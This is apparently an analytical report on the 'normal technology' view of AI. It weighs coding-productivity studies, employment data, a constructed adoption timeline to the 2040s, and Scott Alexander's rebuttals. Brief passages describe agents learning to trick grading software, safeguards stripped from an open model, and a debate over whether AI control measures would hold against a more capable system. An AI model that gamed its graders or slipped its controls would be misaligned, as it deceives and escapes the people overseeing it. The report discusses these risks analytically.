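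Estimates of the time developers spend coding range from 9 to 61 percent. Dubach (2026) puts coding at 25 to 35 percent of the whole process. If it is a third of the work, then by the bottleneck formula from the discussion of growth, making it ten times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of 1.43, and making it instant by a factor of 1.5. After the tenfold improvement, coding takes only about 5 percent of the remaining time, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor expect little from further progress in it.

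The result depends heavily on the estimate that execution is one-third of the work. Instant execution would speed up the whole by a factor of only 1.1 if execution were 9 percent of the work, but by almost 2.6 if it were 61 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor also count design as execution, so execution takes up more of the work than typing code does.

The idea dates back 40 years to *No Silver Bullet*, in which the computer scientist Fred Brooks separated the accidental difficulty of software, such as clumsy programming languages, from the essential difficulty of specifying what a program should do. Better tools remove only the accidental difficulty. By the bottleneck formula, they could make the whole job ten times faster only if that difficulty took up at least 90 percent of the effort.

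The best measurements of the bottleneck come from Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They combined public activity on GitHub, where programmers share and review code, with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. They compared more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI with similarly active developers in the same week a year earlier. They used the earlier group because many developers who seemed not to use AI by 2026 were probably using it privately.

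After adopting every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code. They submitted 2.5 times as many pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues review before merging, but published only 1.3 times as many releases, the finished versions that users can install. Narayanan and Kapoor pair the 30 percent rise in releases with an eightfold rise in lines of code, but the eightfold rise came from agents that work alongside the developer, which raised releases by only 20 percent. Matching each rise in code with its own rise in releases supports their argument slightly better.

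Neither lines of code nor the number of releases measures output well. AI can inflate the number of lines by writing long-winded code, and a team that releases a new version every month may put more into each one without releasing more often. The study also leaves out most software that companies build for their own use.

### Agents in the outer layers

The three-layer argument fails if agents can also decide and deliver. Suppose each layer originally took a third of the time and execution is already ten times faster. If agents then halve delivery time, the overall speed-up rises from 1.43 times to 1.88 times. If they make delivery ten times faster, it rises to 2.5 times.

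Agents already do some of this work. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes a live system with about 406,000 lines of code and five developers, who made 232 releases in 126 days. An engineer asks Claude Code to start each substantial change with a short specification and a failing test, write code until the test passes, and then check that the bug does not return. The agent records the explanations it has ruled out so later sessions don't investigate them again. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes one developer who directed several agents in place of a team at a regulated company with an existing codebase.

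Both are single cases. The database system also shows how hard delivery is. An AI agent had built the first version on another platform, and many of its defects appeared only when real users put it under load. In the words of the paper's title, agents got stuck on "access more than reasoning". This supports the normal technology view's claim that many limits lie outside the AI system, but a company can often grant access much faster than it can reorganise a department.

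In larger samples, agents mostly did smaller jobs. A study of 12,256 agent-written pull requests, cited in *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025), found that agents often renamed variables and tidied code but restructured whole systems less often than people did. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Code changes followed more often when people reviewed other people's code than when an agent was involved. People's comments may have been more useful, or developers may have taken them more seriously.

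High-level planning is still a minimal share of the text that agents produce at OpenAI. This is weak evidence that people make all the decisions, because a decision that determines a month of work may take only one sentence. Supervision figures are more informative. In the six months to July 2026, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours, and agents completed the rest without intervention.

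Agents can also run unattended for much longer when the goal is clear. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that an AI system worked for 19 days without human help on one of the largest tasks in its MirrorCode benchmark, at a cost of $2,600. The best model solved 56 percent of the benchmark.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that as AI takes over a decision, every competitor can make it equally well, so people move on to harder decisions that still give their company an advantage. This explains why companies would keep paying for human judgement, but not how many people they would need. On delivery, they reply that someone has to be accountable for the result, and that today's AI is too unreliable for teams to release important code without understanding it. They cite a dataset of coding sessions in which only 44 percent of agent-written code remained in what users saved.

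Unreliability, however, is a technical limit that better systems could remove. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but argue that society could still choose to keep people accountable through law and professional norms. The delivery layer is therefore much less protected from automation than they suggest when they claim that AI's capability doesn't explain why the layer has resisted it. AI is already taking over testing and routine maintenance, and the case for human control over the rest depends partly on companies choosing to keep people accountable, which they may not do.

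### What the productivity trials found

In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have changed so much that the trial is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still a good reason to distrust self-reports, such as the 50 percent gain that Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey described by O'Reilly.

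METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The table compares the results with those of other studies. Brackets show 95 percent intervals where the study gives them.

| Study | Design | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early Copilot trial, cited in *One Developer Is All You Need* | Randomised; one JavaScript task | 55.8% faster |
| Three-company trial, cited in the same paper | Randomised; 4,867 developers | 26% average productivity gain |
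| METR, early 2025 | Randomised by task; 16 developers | 19% more time (2% to 39% more) |
| METR, original developers again | Randomised by task; 10 developers | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| METR, new developers | Randomised by task; 47 developers | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Early adopters against a forecast based on non-users | 24% more merged pull requests (14.5% to 33.7%) |

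METR considers its newer estimates of the time AI saves unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. For example, if all tasks are equally long and AI saves 60 percent of the time on half of them and nothing on the rest, the average saving is 30 percent. If developers withhold half of the tasks on which AI helps, the trial will measure only 20 percent. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from joining. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran also found it hard to say how long a task took.

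The Microsoft study avoids this problem because nobody had to give up AI. Its adopters chose to use the tools, however, so Murphy-Hill and colleagues used engineers who never adopted them to predict how many pull requests the adopters would otherwise have merged. When they tested the method with a false rollout date of October 2025, they found no effect, as they should have if the method was sound. The gain also lasted through all four months, whereas in an earlier study of the AI code editor Cursor, the benefits faded by the third month.

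Microsoft's engineers already had AI in their code editors, so the 24 percent is the gain that agents added. The adopters in that comparison started in the first week of the rollout and were probably keener than average. The researchers also work for Microsoft, which owns the maker of one of the two tools, and they acknowledge that a merged pull request is not the same as value to users. In the GitHub study, agents working alongside developers increased pull requests by 65 percent and releases by 20 percent. If the same ratio held at Microsoft, 24 percent more pull requests would mean only about 7 percent more releases.

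Researchers also disagree on what to measure. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026), a review of the field, counted 187 indicators of productivity or related outcomes, of which a typical study uses five. It concludes that coding assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer that holds everywhere. By 2026 a moderate gain for most developers seems much more likely than the slowdown of early 2025, though nobody has measured the effect well for the heaviest users.

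### Developers' jobs by age

Employment has fallen most among young developers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 20 percent since late 2022. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates their payroll figures every month, and the October 2026 update still showed a large fall in that age group, modest falls among the next-youngest and growth among older developers.

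AI probably didn't cause the whole decline. With the researchers' fullest controls for other influences, the fall among young workers in exposed occupations becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and the lab attributes the earlier part mainly to other causes. In 2022 and 2023, most AI coding tools did little more than complete lines of code, so it is hard to attribute a sudden drop in hiring to them.

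The change in total employment was milder. Crane and Soto studied American occupations that require a lot of programming. To allow for slow growth in the industries that employ coders, they estimated how many coders there would have been if each industry had kept the same proportion of them. Coder employment was still growing, but even after this adjustment, its growth was about three percentage points a year lower than before ChatGPT. Over a little more than three years, that adds up to about 10 percent fewer coders than on the earlier trend. This is a large effect for a profession that Narayanan and Kapoor say AI won't replace, though it isn't a wave of layoffs.

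Demand for software developers may be recovering. *What is really happening to jobs*, a review from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), reports that job postings for developers grew faster than those for other occupations over the year to mid-2026. Narayanan and Kapoor expect cheaper software to create enough new demand to keep engineers employed, as it has since the 1950s. Crane and Soto think such growth in demand is more likely in the long run, because businesses need time to develop new products.

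The evidence from app stores is less encouraging. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but they found no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that consumer apps compete for a limited amount of attention, while companies still have many processes that software could handle. This explanation is plausible, but it can't be tested with the GitHub data.

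### A special case or an early sign

Software may be unusual. Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply elsewhere because software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI. Programmers can also test code before releasing it and restore an earlier version if it fails. A lawyer can't test a litigation strategy that way, and an insurer can't fully undo the harm of wrongly refusing a customer. Narayanan and Kapoor go further. Since AI hasn't caused mass layoffs even in a field with so few regulations, they expect most other professions to be better protected.

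People who expect faster change can argue that other professions will delegate more once the work is quicker to check. In the example of the hour-long task, cutting the check from 45 minutes to five lowers the success rate an agent needs from 83 to 17 percent, even if the model does not improve. An occupation could then go from delegating almost nothing to a great deal within a couple of years, as Google's programmers did. The decline in junior employment also extends beyond software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find it when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and young customer service workers have fared much like young developers.

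Open-ended work remains a serious obstacle. When Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own research, they handled well-defined ones reliably but failed at the more open-ended parts. In November 2026, Epoch tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Its staff had to grade the work by hand, a sign that checking still takes a lot of human work outside software.

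Software developers adopted AI quickly, which is strong evidence against the idea that workers need decades to take it up, even if their firms need longer to benefit. The small rise in releases supports the other half of the normal technology view, that output grows much more slowly than use. Other occupations will probably follow at very different speeds, partly because some can check results sooner than others. A bookkeeper can compare an agent's entries with bank records the same day, but a school may wait years to find out whether a new way of teaching reading worked.

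## The scenario year by year, from 2025 to the 2040s

Several writers have written dated scenarios without a fast takeoff, but many of them explain the slower pace by assuming that AI stops improving. The normal technology view predicts decades of slow adoption even if AI keeps improving, so these scenarios are only partly useful for describing those decades.

### Dated scenarios by other writers

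The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD. In the slowest, progress halts after 2025. AI systems in 2030 can quickly do tasks that take people hours, but they still make things up and need detailed instructions and review. Possible causes include weaker returns from larger training runs, a shortage of computing power or a fall in investment. This scenario is already out of date, since agents' success rate on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index rose steeply between October 2025 and November 2026.

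*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, also describes a plateau from 2025 to 2029. AI companies run out of good training data, agents learn to trick the software that grades them, and firms take years to fit AI into complicated work. In one ending, a last enormous training run disappoints, AI shares crash, and by 2029 people treat AI as just another tool. In the other, the run succeeds, but hackers strip the safeguards from a freely available rival model, and ransomware spreads through shops, logistics networks and local governments. CFG thinks a future without disruption is unlikely, because even existing AI could change work a great deal.

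The British Government Office for Science expects AI capabilities to keep growing, and lists this among the key findings of *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the online version of its *AI 2030 Scenarios*. The scenarios range from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off".

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), including Narayanan, asked 339 experts about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can book a family holiday and resolve most customer complaints, but it rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. The survey asked the experts to consider only what AI could do, since regulation, social norms or slow integration might keep people from using it. On average, they gave 28 percent to the slow scenario and 23 percent to the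 rapid one, in which AI rivals or surpasses the best human workers.

Those percentages may not be probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the question asked what share of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. Someone could answer 28 percent for "slow" while being certain that most panellists would choose something else. In the institute's later survey on economic effects, economists gave the same slow scenario 38.6 percent and forecasters with excellent records gave it 45 percent.

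*A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025) combines a plateau in AI intelligence with very fast adoption. About 4 percent of people are still smarter than the best AI in 2027, but most jobs don't require that much intelligence. Companies replace office workers with agents and then manual workers with robots. By the end of 2029, unemployment has reached 25 percent and the economy is growing by 20 percent a year. The scenario illustrates how the transition could be fast even if AI progress stopped. Its early dates were wrong. It put the fall in hiring for office work at more than two thirds by autumn 2026, when the actual number of white-collar jobs was about 2 percent lower than in 2023.

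The scenario closest to the normal technology view is Implement Consulting Group's *The hum of progress* (2025), which covers 2026 to 2030. Capability rises throughout, but in a straight line. An agent can work alone for one hour in early 2026 and gains another hour every six months, reaching eight hours in mid-2029 and eleven in 2030. An investment bubble bursts in 2028 and halts the building of data centres for a year. By 2029 a few employees who have mastered long agent tasks are ten times as productive, but most people use agents for such tasks only weekly or monthly.

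Implement's consultants admit that the data might suggest exponential growth, but they chose a straight line because they expect integration, checking and the difficulty of science to slow progress. Integration is a reason for firms to adopt agents slowly, but it doesn't limit how long an agent can work. Implement's figure for summer 2026 was two hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in May 2026 METR found a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80 percent success.

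O'Reilly, the technology publisher, contrasts the normal technology view with an "economic singularity" and lists signs of each, without dates. Job losses across many industries and data centres that stay busy for years would point to the singularity. Agents that still need supervision, and successes in coding that don't carry over to medicine or law, would point to normal technology. O'Reilly also warns that companies adopted the internet gradually and then suddenly, which is a reason to doubt forecasts of steady adoption.

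Dates in such scenarios can become outdated quickly. One forum writer wrote a scenario in 2022 that covered several decades, but decided by April 2023 that its timelines were too long and that many of the events it placed in the 2030s might happen before 2030.

### How to build a timeline from the mechanisms

The timeline below was constructed for this report; Narayanan and Kapoor decline to write dated scenarios. Each element is *stated* (published by Narayanan and Kapoor), *extrapolated* from data or published forecasts, or *assumed*. The assumed elements include every accident and new law after 2026 and every institution described in detail. The figures are for the United States.

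For capability, the timeline starts from METR's time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes and doubles it every seven months, the long-run pace in METR's original study. At that pace, AI's time horizon passes Implement's eleven hours in mid-2027.

The scenario projects AI use by continuing the two logistic curves from the discussion of adoption. It assumes that use will level off at 80 percent of firms and 60 percent of working hours, since some small firms and much hands-on work may never need generative AI. The curve for hours reaches 17 percent at the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues' experts gave a median forecast of 18 percent for 2030, although they had seen an outdated starting figure of 2 percent, about half the later estimate.

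Economic growth follows from hours of use:

growth = baseline + yearly change in (h × g),

where h is the share of working hours in which people use AI and g is the extra output from each of those hours. The baseline is 2.0 percent a year until 2029 and 1.7 percent after that, the typical medium-run and long-run forecasts cited by the Forecasting Research Institute. Those forecasts may already include some benefit from AI, in which case the timeline counts it twice. The extra output starts at 25 percent, Narayanan's figure. It is assumed to stay there until 2034, then rise to 35 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2045 as organisations rebuild their routines.

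### 2025–26, as it happened

AI improved rapidly in 2025 and 2026, but most organisations changed slowly. By late 2026, a quarter of firms used AI, and workers used it for about 6 percent of their working hours. Economic growth had averaged 2.4 percent a year from 2021 to 2025. Employers hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, while experienced workers mostly kept theirs.

Software companies changed the most, though the amount of code their programmers produced grew far more than the number of finished releases. Setbacks included California's ban on Waymo driving on freeways and restrictions on AI in the two largest school districts.

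### 2027: more documents, similar bills

By the end of 2027, if the trend continues, AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on software tasks about 20 hours long. Narayanan and Kapoor have said AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. A third of firms use AI, and it assists with 9 percent of working hours. The economy grows by 2.5 percent, with AI contributing half a percentage point. The hiring gap for beginners persists and starts to show among people in their late twenties.

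An imaginary law firm with 200 lawyers now has agents draft its motions and document requests overnight. A partner checks every citation, because a judge would fine the firm for an invented one. The firm's opponents have the same agents, so a commercial dispute that used to produce 40 motions now produces 90, and clients pay about as much as before. The firm hires 12 graduates instead of its usual 20.

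In the autumn, an overloaded federal court limits how many pages each side may file. The limit reduces clients' bills more than the software did. In most states, tenants facing eviction still can't get legal advice from a chatbot, because nobody has settled whether that counts as practising law without a licence.

### 2028–29: a crash and an accident

In 2028 investors lose confidence that AI companies can repay what they have borrowed, and construction of data centres stops for a year. The assumption of a crash comes from Implement Consulting Group. It fits the normal technology view because Narayanan and Kapoor, as the journalist Derek Thompson notes, regard bubbles as normal for a new technology. Growth averages an assumed 1.5 percent over the two years, compared with 2.6 percent without the crash. Many firms blame AI for layoffs, though most are cutting jobs because they are short of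 money.

AI use continues to spread because the existing data centres still work and their owners cut prices to fill them. By the end of 2029, 51 percent of firms are projected to use AI, and workers to use it in 14 percent of working hours. If the trend in software task length continues, AI can by then complete tasks that would take a person more than five working weeks.

Writing in Asterisk with the AI 2027 team, Narayanan and Kapoor said they expect the world in early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs. They also wouldn't be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. The timeline includes both statements but omits a third joint expectation, that AI in early 2029 won't be able to discover new science independently, because it fits poorly with capability that keeps rising so fast.

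The accident happens in a group of 30 hospitals that use the same agent to recommend drug doses. Nurses have to approve each dose, but after a year of almost perfect recommendations they approve most of them within seconds. One weekend in 2029, a laboratory changes the units it uses to report kidney function. The agent misreads the results in all 30 hospitals at once, and eleven patients die before a pharmacist notices.

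The Food and Drug Administration suspends the product within two days and allows it back after four months, once its maker has added a check on units. Six states respond with laws that require a named clinician to approve each treatment decision individually. The laws have no end date and also cover products with much better safety records.

### 2030–34: waiting for evidence

If the trend continued, AI could complete software tasks that would take a person more than a year by the end of 2031 and about 40 years by the end of 2034, though nobody could test the latter figure. In the scenario, three quarters of firms use AI by this point, and it assists with a third of working hours. Economic growth averages 2.6 percent a year, of which AI contributes 0.9 points.

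The timeline is weakest at these capability levels. Critics could reasonably ask why an AI that can complete a year-long project isn't strong AGI, which Narayanan and Kapoor agree would not be normal if it arrived this soon. The timeline depends on the long tasks being self-contained and having clear tests, and on AI remaining much worse at learning an organisation's unwritten rules or noticing that its instructions no longer make sense. If a system that good at software also learned to do those things quickly, the later dates would be far too late.

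By the start of 2030, labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, has fallen from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 61 percent, the economists' median forecast. Much of the fall comes from the population ageing. Employers that stopped training beginners in the 2020s now compete for the few people in their early thirties who can judge an AI agent's work, and those people's salaries rise sharply.

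An imaginary school district with 40,000 pupils bans generative AI in 2026. In 2030 it lets ten schools try an AI reading tutor with six-year-olds, but waits for the children's test results at age nine before going further. The results arrive in 2033, by which time the tutor's maker has replaced the underlying model six times. Children who practised reading aloud to the tutor did better than their peers, while those who mostly had it read to them did not. In 2034 the district adopts the tutor for practice only. It employs as many teachers as before, partly because their contract requires it and partly because the children need adult supervision.

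In 2032, a wave of automated ransomware (adapted from CFG's darker ending) closes the district's offices for three weeks. Afterwards, many public bodies disconnect their agents from payroll and personal records, and some take two years to reconnect them.

Transport is also changing slowly. Murphy and colleagues' expert panel expected driverless cars to provide 20 percent of American ride-hailing trips in 2030. Waymo provided 250,000 rides a week in April 2025 and more than half a million in November 2026, which is about 0.5 percent of American ride-hailing trips based on the panel's estimate of the market. If Waymo's rides keep doubling every 19 months and the market stays the same size, it will reach 20 percent in early 2035.

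### 2035–39: reorganisation

The largest economic gains come in these years, more than a decade after ChatGPT. About 80 percent of firms use AI, so hardly any growth comes from new adopters. By the end of 2039, AI assists with 49 percent of working hours, and each of those hours produces more because firms have redesigned work around AI. Growth averages 3.5 percent a year, but would average 2.5 percent without the assumed rise in output per assisted hour. That assumption is based on the surge in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

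One of the 30 hospitals from the 2029 accident is an example of the redesign. In 2035 its state amends the law so that a doctor can approve a whole class of decisions in advance, such as adjusting blood pressure medicine within set limits. The hospital then has an agent order tests before a patient's first appointment and runs its scanners in the evenings. A doctor still makes the diagnosis and is accountable for it, but a patient with suspected heart failure now starts treatment after four days instead of five weeks.

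The hospital cuts its billing and scheduling staff from 900 to 500 and hires more nurses. Across the economy, experienced office workers lose their jobs in large numbers for the first time, because the routines they managed have disappeared. A 52-year-old billing clerk has little chance of becoming a nurse. Several states respond by requiring large employers to pay for retraining or to spread job cuts over several years. These requirements delay reorganisation in insurance and banking.

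### The 2040s: supervised work

By 2045 the hours curve has almost flattened, at 57 percent. Growth slows to 2.6 percent a year because most organisations have already made the change. AI outperforms people on nearly all self-contained intellectual tasks. As Narayanan predicts, people have fundamentally reorganised work, and most jobs consist of directing and controlling AI systems. People still outperform AI in many jobs, as he and Kapoor expect.

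Experts differ on whether AGI would have arrived by then. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 update, the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they do, the median date for that agreement was 2050, with a 25 percent chance of 2039 or earlier. To count as AGI, AI had to beat a strong professional at 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

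Economists forecast lower labor force participation in 2050 than the Congressional Budget Office does. Their overall median is 58.3 percent, while the office projects about 62 percent. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives their forecasts as 59.2 percent with slow AI progress and 57.0 percent with moderate progress, so the two differ less from each other than either does from the office's projection.

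The imaginary law firm has 120 lawyers in 2045 and handles three times as many cases as it did in 2027. Its lawyers spend most of their time deciding what a client should want and negotiating with the other side. Since 2043 its state has let an AI system decide disputes over less than $5,000 if both parties agree, and either party can appeal to a human judge. Almost everyone accepts the system's decisions. A proposal to extend it to child custody fails in the legislature by a wide margin, even though tests suggest its decisions would be more consistent than judges' decisions.

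### The timeline in a table

M marks a measured figure, S an element stated by Narayanan and Kapoor, E an extrapolation and A an assumption. Levels are for the end of each period unless the table gives another date.

| Period | Software task AI completes 80% of the time | Firms using AI | Working hours with AI | Growth a year | Jobs | Setbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | 3 hours, May 2026 (M) | 25% (M) | 6%, mid-2026 (M) | 2.4%, 2021–25 average (M) | Less hiring of young people for exposed work (M) | Freeway ban, school bans (M) |
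| 2027 | 20 hours (E) | 33% (E) | 9% (E) | 2.5% (E) | Gap reaches the late twenties (E) | Courts swamped with filings (A) |
| 2028–29 | 5 weeks (E) | 51% (E) | 14% (E) | 1.5% (A) | Layoffs in a weak economy (A) | Investment crash, hospital deaths, strict state laws (A) |
| 2030–34 | Over a year by the end of 2031 (E) | 75% (E) | 33% (E) | 2.6% (E) | Shortage of experienced staff (A) | Ransomware wave (A) |
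| 2035–39 | Too long to test (E) | 80% (E) | 49% (E) | 3.5% (A) | Experienced office workers displaced (A) | Laws that slow job cuts (A) |
| 2040–45 | Too long to test (E) | 80% (E) | 57% (E) | 2.6% (A) | Most people direct and control AI (S) | Legislature rejects AI rulings on child custody (A) |

### Where the path would break

One year of very high growth would not disprove the slow-adoption scenario, since economies often rebound after a recession, as the American economy did in 2021 when it grew by about 6 percent. Several years of growth above 4 percent before 2035, without a recession beforehand or a boom in data-centre construction, would be much harder to reconcile with the scenario. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the United States has not averaged more than 3.5 percent growth over a ten-year period since 1992–2001, and even the postwar boom averaged about 4 percent.

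Some forecasts show faster growth than the slow-adoption path. Anthropic's economists have modelled modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for 2030, and Mathrubhumi reports that the extreme one has growth of 15 percent a year. i-SCOOP's *How AI could shape economic growth in 2030 according to Anthropic* reports that the typical respondent's answers imply something close to the substantial scenario, in which GDP in 2030 is 10 percent higher than it would be without AI. On the timeline above, the gain by then is about 4 percent. Reaching 10 percent would take growth of about 4 percent a year from 2027 to 2030. However, Anthropic's model leaves out policy responses and business cycles, so it omits some of what slows growth on the slow-adoption path.

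If AI progress is rapid, economists expect labour force participation to fall to about 59 percent by 2030, two percentage points lower than in this timeline. The annual rate was last below 60 percent in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs.

Regulated sectors could hand decisions to AI much earlier than the timeline allows, which would make the timeline wrong even if growth were still modest. This would be the case if, by 2032, a quarter of American hospitals let AI start treatments on its own, ordinary liability insurance covered it, and courts routinely accepted AI rulings in contested cases. Licensing, liability and trust would then have stopped being barriers within six years. A single hospital that let AI prescribe without approval would be little evidence against the timeline.

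In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan accepted one further break, saying the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. The break would come if the improved systems also shortened the later stages, for instance by learning an insurer's unwritten rules in a week. Faster progress on benchmarks wouldn't be enough, because the timeline already allows AI's abilities to run far ahead of their use. The break would probably appear first in the share of working hours. If that share passed 30 percent before 2030, about twice what the curve predicts, firms would be adopting AI faster than they adopted electricity or computers.

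## How the authors of fast-takeoff scenarios replied

The AI 2027 team expects such a break soon. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the team's 2025 reply for the AI Futures Project, Scott Alexander wrote that AI would enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. He said the resulting models would be so capable that most of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about what AI can't do would be irrelevant. He called this the two teams' biggest disagreement, then disputed six theses.

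### Adoption and learning

The first thesis is that advanced AI will spread slowly because people fear its mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor supported it by citing about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still rely on decades-old statistical techniques. Alexander considers these tools a relic of the 2010s, when AI had few other uses. He thinks the boldest users set the pace of adoption. In July 2025, for example, an untested update led Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler". Its owner took it down briefly, and people went back to asking it factual questions.

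Grok's case shows that people tolerate an unreliable system when its mistakes do them little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about work in which mistakes are serious, so the example is hardly relevant to their claim. Alexander's point about bold users applies much better to AI companies, which can start using a new model the day it is ready.

Alexander next disputes that AI progress has strict speed limits. Self-driving cars took two decades, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours of driving. He concludes that AI systems learn slowly because they learn little from each example (poor data efficiency), and he sees no reason for that to last. He extends the argument to social knowledge, since ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day and a more efficient learner might extract a good deal of social science from them.

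The comparison makes people look like somewhat faster learners than they are, because the teenager has already spent 16 years learning to see and move. Alexander also leaves out the time it takes to prove that a system has learned. A new driver gets a licence after a short test because examiners know roughly how people who pass it will drive. Nobody knows that about a new AI system, so however quickly it learned, its maker still needs a long run of tasks without a failure to show that it is reliable.

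Olivia Helen S.'s *AI is not normal technology* made many of Alexander's points with evidence from a year later. She published it before seeing his reply.

### Superintelligence, control and remote risks

Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Alexander answers with a 2017 parody, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which uses similar arguments to conclude that no machine could be larger than a person. Size is also hard to define. It's unclear whether a long, thin snake is larger than a human, but a jumbo jet plainly is. Likewise, nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but both were certainly cleverer than a tree shrew. This is a good defence of the word "superintelligence", but it doesn't address the harder question of how far a machine could surpass people.

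The fourth thesis concerns safety. Alignment means training AI systems to behave in line with people's values, while control means limiting the harm they can do even if that training fails. Narayanan and Kapoor favour control through auditing, monitoring and restricted access. To stop fraudulent emails, for instance, they would rely more on email filters than on models that refuse to write them. In their guide, they say that control without alignment doesn't seem particularly hard.

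Alexander accepts control as a way to gain time while AI is close to human level, but doubts that it would hold against a much more capable adversary. He borrows a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided security threats into Mossad (the Israeli intelligence service) and everyone else. A good password is enough against everyone else. A spy agency needs good computer security, but it also has to care whether its own staff are loyal. The analogy depends on AI systems becoming that capable and turning hostile.

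Alexander's last two objections are about planning. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if the true risk may be zero and further research could settle the matter. They count catastrophic misalignment as speculative, but not nuclear war. Alexander replies that forecasters can't attach an objective probability to nuclear war either. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasts for such a war before 2050 were below 16 percent and a quarter were above 40 percent. He also recalls early March 2020, when some people dismissed a Covid pandemic as too speculative to prepare for. He admits that other scares came to nothing, but thinks people should still act on their best guess.

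He takes Narayanan and Kapoor to mean that governments should give speculative risks low priority, though he acknowledges that they never explicitly recommend this. He also argues that even a crisis 25 or 100 years away deserves some preparation now, since people today regret that earlier generations overused antibiotics and built too few houses.

### When AI does the research

Most of these disputes would matter much less if AI stayed near its present level. In Alexander's account, AI companies are the first to benefit from automated research because they face little regulation and already know how to use their own models. He says the systems they build then help remove barriers to adoption everywhere else.

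Suppose connecting an agent to an insurer's records takes 10,000 hours of engineering. Five engineers would need about a year. A thousand copies of an AI system as good as those engineers would need ten hours, if they could divide the work perfectly. An estimate of how long adoption takes can therefore be badly wrong if it assumes that people do this work. But the AI system would not speed up steps that depend on people's schedules, such as the fraud team's Thursday meetings in the earlier example.

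Narayanan and Kapoor discussed self-improvement only briefly in their original essay. They argued that benefits and harms come mainly from deployment, so their conclusions would hold even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast. They also doubted that more research means more progress. The number of AI papers was doubling in less than two years, but researchers have a history of crowding around popular ideas, and neglected neural networks for decades. A study of more than a billion citations found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more. They therefore predicted that the automation of AI research would increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement arrives.

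Alexander agrees that there will be no such moment. His model has very steep curves but no jumps, and he compares it to Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous although "you still wouldn’t want to ski down it". He also reads Narayanan and Kapoor as admitting that AI research is moving very fast by every measure. They admitted only that the number of papers was growing fast, and they questioned whether those papers amounted to progress.

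They answered more fully in the September 2025 guide. They didn't think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because AI systems can't overcome the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI by improving their own design. These obstacles include drug trials, data that exists only inside firms, and institutions that have to agree to change. They also thought the field was nowhere close to self-improvement, and said they had found many more unsolved research problems than they expected. But they conceded that if self-improvement did happen, their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong.

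### Narayanan's four kinds of progress

By July 2026 Narayanan took the prospect more seriously. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said that self-improvement was achievable in the lab, and asked his audience to suppose that it happened within a year. He objected to the common assumption that everything else would follow. In his view there are four separate kinds of progress, and none implies any of the others:

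- *Recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system builds its own successor.
- *Humanlike AI*, which matches people across a range of mental abilities, including creativity.
- *Economically transformative AI*, which performs a wide range of valuable work.
- *Superintelligence*, which people often expect to cure cancer and other diseases.

"Building its own successor" can mean very different things. A language model might suggest thousands of small changes to its design, test them automatically and keep the ones that work. Narayanan calls this glorified hyperparameter search, an automated search for better settings that researchers have done for years. At the other extreme, AI would have to replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve it.

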